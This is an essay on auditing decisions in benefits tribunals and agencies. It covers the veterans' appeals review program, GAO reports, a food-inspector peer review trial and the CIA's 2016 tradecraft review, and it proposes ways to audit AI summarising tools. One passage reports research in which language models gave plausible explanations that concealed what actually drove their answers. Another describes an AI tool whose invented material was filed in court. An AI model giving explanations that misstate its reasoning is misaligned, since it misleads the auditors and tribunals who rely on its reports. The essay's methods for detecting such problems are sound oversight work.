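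Studies of forecasters can relate written reasoning to accuracy, because forecasts can be checked against events. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, found that a program could predict forecasters' skill from the language of their written explanations. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, found that the best forecasters more often compared an event with similar past events and weighed conflicting views. Reviewers could score a decision process on both habits.

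But a habit that good forecasters have may not help people who adopt it to earn a score. In the forecasting tournament, rewarding people partly for such habits worked less well than rewarding accuracy alone. Process scores may therefore be more useful for finding weak decisions than for motivating people to make good ones.

Unreliable scores also make the correlation between careful process and accuracy look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.3, scores from one reviewer with a reliability of 0.37 will show a correlation of only about 0.18 (0.3 × √0.37). Scores from three reviewers, with a reliability of 0.61, will show about 0.23. A study that finds no correlation may therefore have used too few reviewers.

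The tribunal could test its own sheet on closed appeals where later evidence showed whether the decision was right. Reviewers who don't know the answer would score the files, and the auditor would compare the error rates of high-scoring and low-scoring decisions. If 10 per cent of the high-scoring decisions and 20 per cent of the low-scoring ones were wrong, the auditor would need about 200 files in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Appeals that later evidence settles aren't typical of the rest, so a good result would support the sheet but wouldn't prove that it works for every kind of case. The tribunal should drop any item whose scores are no higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, unless the item protects something else, such as the appellant's right to reasons.

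## Whether audits improve decisions, and what should follow a bad finding

A scoring sheet can work well without changing decisions, because somebody has to act on the scores. Few researchers have tested whether audits improve decisions. In the strongest direct test, which covered nearly 600,000 veterans' appeals, the audit had no detectable effect.

### The veterans' appeals experiment

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute government decisions on their benefits, usually for a disability. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a specialist court. For nearly 15 years the Board picked between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to full-time staff attorneys for review. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted the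 program to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court reversed or sent back.

Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed decisions should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this to test the program in *Quality review of mass adjudication* and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Even at 5 per cent, the attorneys reviewed about 30,000 decisions, enough to detect a change of half a percentage point in an outcome that follows one decision in twenty.

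However, if judges took more care with every draft because any draft might go to the attorneys, both groups would have improved equally and the comparison would not have shown it.

Over the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the study by the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

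Those two figures don't necessarily conflict. If veterans appeal 8 decisions in every 100 and the court returns 6 of them, the other 92 could all be sound. Comparing reviews of the same decisions is more damaging. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, two of the researchers report that the attorneys found defective reasoning in those decisions at one-sixth of the court's rate.

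Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. The Board used the attorneys' findings both to show judges what to correct and to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which could affect its funding. Every extra error the attorneys found would have helped a veteran but lowered the rate. The Board counted errors very leniently, so the attorneys had little to correct. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and said it had wasted talented lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number".

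An earlier outside audit may have contributed. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Veterans' Benefits* that the Board's method made its decisions look less accurate than they were. By 2005, according to GAO's follow-up, the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead to a reversal or a return. That change was reasonable, since a misspelled name doesn't make a decision wrong, but it gave reviewers more discretion to decide that an error didn't count.

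### What the Government Accountability Office found later

GAO reviewed the Board again in 2023. By then reviewers could record an error only if it was "undebatable", and only if most of the review team and its chief agreed. In the 2022 financial year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts decided under the Board's newer rules, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that judges could ignore the memoranda, and that the Board didn't check whether they had corrected the errors before the decisions went out.

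The accuracy rate was hard to verify. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and it supplied two versions of later data that didn't match.

Meanwhile the court was returning, wholly or in part, more than 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for these returns concerned poor explanations. Board officials replied that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, which gives the court wide scope to return cases. They also said that many returns follow a settlement between the parties, without a judge examining the case. Both points are fair, but the Board had never analysed the causes of the returns, so it couldn't know how many it might have prevented.

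In 2024 the Board assigned more than one official to the calculation and began requiring a written reply from each judge who receives a memorandum. It refused to study why its judges decide similar cases differently, arguing that forcing consistency would threaten their independence. GAO had asked only for a study, and it still listed all four of its recommendations as open in its 2024 updates.

### The food inspectors' trial

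Peer review among inspectors has had better results. Ho's *Does peer review work?* describes a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. Half of the department's food-safety inspectors took part in peer review for about four months. They visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. At weekly meetings, the group worked through the rules that had caused the most disagreement, and the department turned the answers into guidance.

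The paired inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when looking at the same kitchens. Ho then compared more than 28,000 ordinary inspections by people in the two groups. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and it appeared to make them more consistent with one another. The department later made peer review permanent.

The trial doesn't show that fewer people got food poisoning. An inspector who records more violations may be noticing more or have become stricter. An inspection is also easier to repeat than a legal decision, because two people can look at the same refrigerator.

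Even so, the differences between the two programs suggest why one changed behaviour. The inspectors learned about every disagreement within minutes, from a colleague doing the same job, and nobody published the results as a measure of the department's success. At the Board, according to Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), judges received a memorandum only when the reviewing attorneys found an error, and the staff attorneys who had helped write the draft decision didn't receive it. Their *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends quick feedback, including praise, for everyone who worked on a decision.

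The two studies covered very different jobs, so other explanations are possible. A benefits tribunal could run a trial by assigning half its members at random to peer review, in which two members read the same file separately and then compare notes. It could then give both groups copies of closed files in which the software's summary omits an important letter. If peer review raised the share of members who found the letter from 20 to 40 per cent, about 80 test readings in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The tribunal would need more readings if each member read several files.

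### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing often becomes a ritual. Auditors rarely have time to examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking it. The organisation then puts its effort into making that system auditable. According to Power, this can go wrong when the audit has no effect on the work, or when the work changes to suit the audit, as when a teacher spends class time documenting the lesson.

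The veterans' program fits the first description well. It had random samples, expert reviewers, checklists and an annual figure, but veterans' appeals continued as before.

The best reply to Power is that an institution can find out whether its audit has become a ritual. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest comparing the reviewers' verdicts with another measure. If the court sends back decisions the reviewers had called "error-free" as often as decisions nobody reviewed, the agency may need to reconsider its standard. They also warn that reviewers under pressure to report good figures can relax a standard without anyone formally changing it. An outside body could guard against this by scoring some of the same older files every year and checking whether the internal reviewers' scores have drifted upwards.

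An institution should also separate the two jobs that the Board combined. If the tribunal's published fault rate came only from the outside body's random sample, the internal unit would have no reason to avoid finding errors.

### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams makes a related complaint about legal AI. The New York courts and bar associations want to know how often AI tools fail at particular tasks, but hardly anyone has measured this, so they ask for training, written policies, approval procedures and human review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy that lawyers must independently verify an AI tool's output, and one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. Among other measures, the court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. When the New York courts' technology division approves an AI tool, it confirms that the tool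 is technically safe to use, but not that it suits any particular task.

This is a serious objection to process audits that only check whether someone completed a step. An auditor who confirms that every panel member ticked "I have reviewed the summary" learns almost nothing about the summaries.

The objection is much weaker against an audit that takes measurements. Auditors can measure error rates by reading 150 files in full, by planting letters in test copies and by recording how many wrong recommendations a reviewer catches. Williams would reply that such local tests are small, differ from place to place and burden the people least equipped to run them. Tribunals that use the same tool could address this by sharing test files and a common way of counting errors, although each would still need to test its own scans and settings.

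### Reasons invented after the fact

If staff know that an auditor will read their reasons, they may write them to satisfy the auditor. Officials did this long before AI. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had decided to add it before they looked for a reason. The judges could see this only because the record contained emails and drafts as well as the official explanation.

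A language model makes such reasons easier to produce. In seconds, the tribunal's model could write a careful explanation for refusing an appeal and another for granting it. The explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a series of worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on the next question, even when it was wrong, and hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Those models are now old, but their explanations read well, so the problem is hard for an auditor to notice.

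Caputo suggests tying each explanation to specific evidence, checking the citations against the record, and testing the model's stated reasons on similar cases. For example, the tribunal's software might recommend refusing an appeal, with the stated reason that the only supporting letter is three years old. The auditor can give the letter a recent date in a test copy. If the software still recommends refusal but now gives a different reason, the letter's age probably didn't drive the first recommendation.

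Auditors can't do this with a panel, because its members will remember the case. Auditors can instead compare the final reasons with notes and drafts from before the decision, and with the log of pages the members opened. If the reasons discuss a report that nobody opened until after the vote, somebody added that discussion after the vote. People often understand their reasons better once they write them down, so a later explanation isn't always dishonest, but the auditor should record when each reason first appeared.

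### Delay and defensive paperwork

Veterans with a disputed claim waited an average of about seven years for a resolution, according to SIEPR. In one quarter of 2016, the department counted 7 per cent of cases as resolved because the veteran had died. A review that delays decisions can therefore harm the people it is supposed to protect.

It also takes time from people who have little to spare. A veterans' judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. Demands for fuller reasons add to the load. Cases that the court had sent back, often for poor explanations, made up almost 14 per cent of the Board's work in the 2022 financial year. Better explanations the first time might have prevented much of this extra work, but a court that is never satisfied would create work without improving any result.

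The tribunal can avoid most of the delay by reviewing decisions after it issues them. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that this doesn't slow the adjudicator down, but that reviewing a decision before it is issued allows a correction before anyone suffers from the mistake. A sensible compromise is to review the random sample afterwards and hold back only a few kinds of decision for review first, such as those that would leave somebody without income.

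Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. Logs that the software creates automatically take none of the panel's time, and auditors can use the scoring sheet to give credit for answering the strongest contrary evidence, regardless of length. The auditors should also report the hours the audit takes. A new form that adds ten minutes to each of 10,000 cases a year would add about 1,670 hours of work, more than twice the 720 hours needed to review 300 files.

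### A review ordered to discredit a conclusion

People in power can also order a review because they dislike the answer. In December 2016 President Obama asked the US intelligence agencies to assess Russia's activities around that year's election. They concluded, among other things, that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, told the agency's analysts to review how the assessment was produced.

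CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is a process audit, with ICD 203 as its main standard. It found real faults:

- The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment, and colleagues in other agencies had less than two days to comment before formal review began.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau had no part in it.
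- The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in the judgment about Putin's aim, although it relied mainly on one secret report. The National Security Agency's "moderate confidence" fitted the standards better.
- The authors left out credible reports suggesting that Putin cared less about who won.
- Agency heads attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior CIA managers. The main text then referred to it in support of the judgment.

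The review also found the sourcing unusually thorough, with 173 intelligence reports cited, and called the assessment as a whole defensible. The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence behind the secret report and concluded that the authors had chosen the most consistent reading of it. People who drafted the assessment said they hadn't felt pressured to reach particular conclusions.

Ratcliffe nevertheless announced that three former officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals" to harm Trump. In *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, DiResta (2025) objects that the CIA had criticised a process, and its director presented that criticism as disproof of the conclusion. DiResta, who led one of the research teams that studied Russian social media activity for the Senate, cites evidence, gathered after the assessment, that Russia had worked to help Trump. Brian Taylor, a scholar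 at Syracuse University quoted in Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia’s Support* (2025), says the review didn't deal with the underlying evidence.

Other critics doubt the motive for the review. Finley, in *On CIA Director Ratcliffe and the Politicization of Intelligence*, argues that nobody intended a genuine review, and notes that Ratcliffe soon made a criminal referral to the FBI. By April 2026 the FBI was preparing to interview about six witnesses in a criminal inquiry into John Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Sources* (2026). The inquiry seemed to centre on his 2023 testimony to Congress about the assessment. Brennan's lawyer said the inquiry had no legal justification.

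The review's defenders also have a case. CIA (2025) said that career staff with decades of experience carried out the review, and that its purpose was objectivity and transparency. The Washington Times (2025) reports Ratcliffe's view that the president had trusted him to help end the "weaponization" of intelligence. The defenders' best argument is that the review quotes emails from December 2016 in which two senior CIA officers asked Brennan to remove the disputed judgment because it was weakly supported and unnecessary. Those emails are evidence about the process, whatever Ratcliffe's reasons for wanting them published.

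The findings support lowering the stated confidence in one judgment, but they don't show that the judgment was false or that anyone falsified intelligence. The review also has some of the faults it describes. The CIA finished it in less than two months without coordinating it with the other agencies, and the director who chose the case had a long record of challenging the Russia investigation.

The US Social Security Administration misused reviews in a similar way in the early 1980s, when it singled out the judges who granted claims most often and reviewed their decisions. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that lawsuits and political opposition ended the program, and that a court criticised its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". Such targeting is much harder when somebody with no stake in the results draws a random sample. When a single important decision needs its own review, the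 reviewers could apply the same tests to several comparable decisions to show whether its faults were unusual. They should also say at the start of the report whether their findings affect the decision's conclusion, because many people will hear about the report only from politicians.

### Which findings should reopen a decision

A fault in the process doesn't always mean that the tribunal should decide the case again. Since 2015, courts in England have normally had to refuse a remedy if the result would highly likely have been much the same without the fault. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a veteran who appeals must normally show that an error did some harm.

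An appellant who doesn't know a letter was missing can't show that it mattered. If an audit finds a letter missing, the tribunal itself should therefore check whether it mattered by restoring it and giving the file to a new panel. A second reviewer should confirm the fault first, because a single reviewer's finding is often unreliable.

| What the audit finds | What happens to the decision | What happens to the procedure |
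|---|---|---|
| A missing document would have changed the result | The tribunal reopens it | The tribunal finds and fixes the cause |
| A missing document would have changed only the reasons | The appellant gets new reasons and a new time limit for appeal | The same |
| No member read any evidence beyond the summary | A new panel hears the case | Members must open the main evidence before they vote |
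| Nobody answered an objection about the law or a central fact | A new panel considers the objection | The written reasons must answer recorded objections |
| The panel didn't know that its main source was doubtful | The tribunal seeks better evidence, and reopens the case if this could change the result | Summaries must keep the doubt |
| The tool left out only duplicates, or members didn't write down their first views | It stands | The tribunal changes the tool's settings or the form |

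The third row is the most debatable. Another hearing takes time and may raise false hopes if a new panel would almost certainly refuse the appeal again. But the appellant had a right to a decision by people who had considered the evidence, and a confident prediction about the result is least reliable when nobody has read the file.

The tribunal should be more careful about reopening decisions that went in the appellant's favour. Someone who received a benefit honestly may have spent it on rent. Unless the law requires repayment or the person committed fraud, it would usually be fairer to correct the mistake for future payments only. The audit should still count these errors, or the published figures will make it look as though the tribunal errs only by refusing claims.

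### From one case to a whole class

If software caused the fault in one file, it has probably caused it in others. Suppose the audit finds six missed letters in 300 files, and five of them are handwritten. The tribunal could then:

1. List every appeal since it introduced the tool in which the file has handwritten pages, say 1,500 of the year's 10,000.
2. Have staff read those pages and compare them with what the panel received.
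3. Restore any relevant letter and send the file to a new panel.
4. Check a random sample of the other 8,500 files, in case the fault extends further than handwriting.

Staff would probably find about 170 missed letters. If one in six changes the result, about 28 people would receive a benefit that the tribunal had wrongly refused. The search would take much less work than reopening all 10,000 appeals, and nobody would have to complain first.

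When an institution can't re-examine every case, it has to decide who bears the consequences. In Massachusetts, a chemist at a state laboratory had falsified drug tests for years. In 2017 the state's highest court made prosecutors identify the convictions they could still prove without the chemist's work, and they dropped more than 21,000 others. Otherwise, each defendant would have had to hire a lawyer and show that a particular test was false. Similarly, in May 2020 the Australian government said it would refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts raised under its Robodebt scheme, without asking each person to prove the correct figure.

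Such a default is reasonable when the fault affected the central evidence and the institution caused it. It would be excessive for the tribunal's 1,500 files, since most contain no missed letter and staff can check them all.

### Suspending the tool and publishing the results

The tribunal should set limits before the audit begins, because a manager who has just bought a tool will tend to find reasons to keep it. For example, the tribunal might investigate if the tool misses an important letter in more than 1 per cent of files, and stop using the summaries if it does so in more than 3 per cent. It also needs to know what would replace the tool, since members working without it might miss more letters.

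A partial suspension is often better. Tribunal members could read handwritten pages themselves and keep using the tool for typed ones. Before restoring the full service, the tribunal should test the repaired version on the files where the tool failed and on a new random sample, since a repair can fix the known failures and cause new ones.

The tribunal should publish the number of files its reviewers read, how it chose them, what counted as a fault, how many faults they found and how many decisions changed. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that the public can't interpret an accuracy rate without knowing the exact criteria behind it. The tribunal should present the figures in the same form each year, even when they are bad. It should leave out appellants' names and individual members' scores, but it should write to every person whose case contained a serious fault, such as the appellant whose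 letter was on page 212, because they won't be able to identify their own cases from the published figures.

### Deference to audit

When an institution doesn't correct itself, people can go to court, and a judge must decide how much an audit should count in the institution's favour. Caputo proposes a rule for US agencies called deference to audit. The court would ask whether the agency had met a defined audit standard, for example by completing a Dossier, with its tests and monitoring, and obtaining independent verification. It would do this instead of relying on the agency's expertise alone or examining the software itself. If the agency had met the standard, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. The court would be more sceptical of an agency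 that hadn't met the standard.

No court has adopted the rule, but it has some clear advantages. Judges are better at checking whether an agency followed a procedure than at evaluating a language model, and an agency would know in advance what it had to do. Caputo argues that the rule would also reduce paperwork overall, because one evaluation of a system can support thousands of decisions.

The veterans' program is the strongest argument against courts deferring to audits. A court that deferred to the Board's audit would have accepted random samples, expert reviewers and a 94 per cent accuracy rate as signs of good work. Caputo's requirement for independent verification would help, since GAO eventually found that the Board had lost data and wasn't checking whether judges corrected their errors. But GAO reported this in 2023, about 25 years after the program began.

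A general audit is also of little use to the court in judging one person's case. A search tool that finds 98 per cent of important letters might deserve the presumption, but it would still have missed the letter on page 212. The presumption should therefore cover only the choice of tool, and the agency should still have to show that the panel considered the evidence in that appeal. Otherwise the audit would make it harder for people whose letters the tool missed to win.

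Challengers would also need access to the evidence. The Dossier would be of little use to them if the agency had never tested for the relevant fault, so a court should let the challenger's expert run new tests, in confidence if the vendor claims secrecy. Many tasks that agencies give to AI have no settled standard yet, so agencies could choose tests they expect to pass.

A court that finds an agency acted unlawfully can set the agency's decisions aside, or send them back while leaving them in force. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision made with a faulty tool could leave millions of people waiting, including many whom the fault never affected. Sending decisions back without cancelling them would usually be better, unless the tool had systematically refused benefits to people entitled to them. The court could also forbid one use of the tool, or order outside audits if the agency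 had repeatedly failed to check its own work.

To make deference to audit safer, the agency should have to show how often its reviewers miss planted faults, what share of confirmed faults it corrected, and whether decisions that passed review turned out better than unreviewed ones. The Board of Veterans' Appeals chose drafts for review at random, so it could have made the last comparison from its own records and learned years earlier that its program wasn't working.
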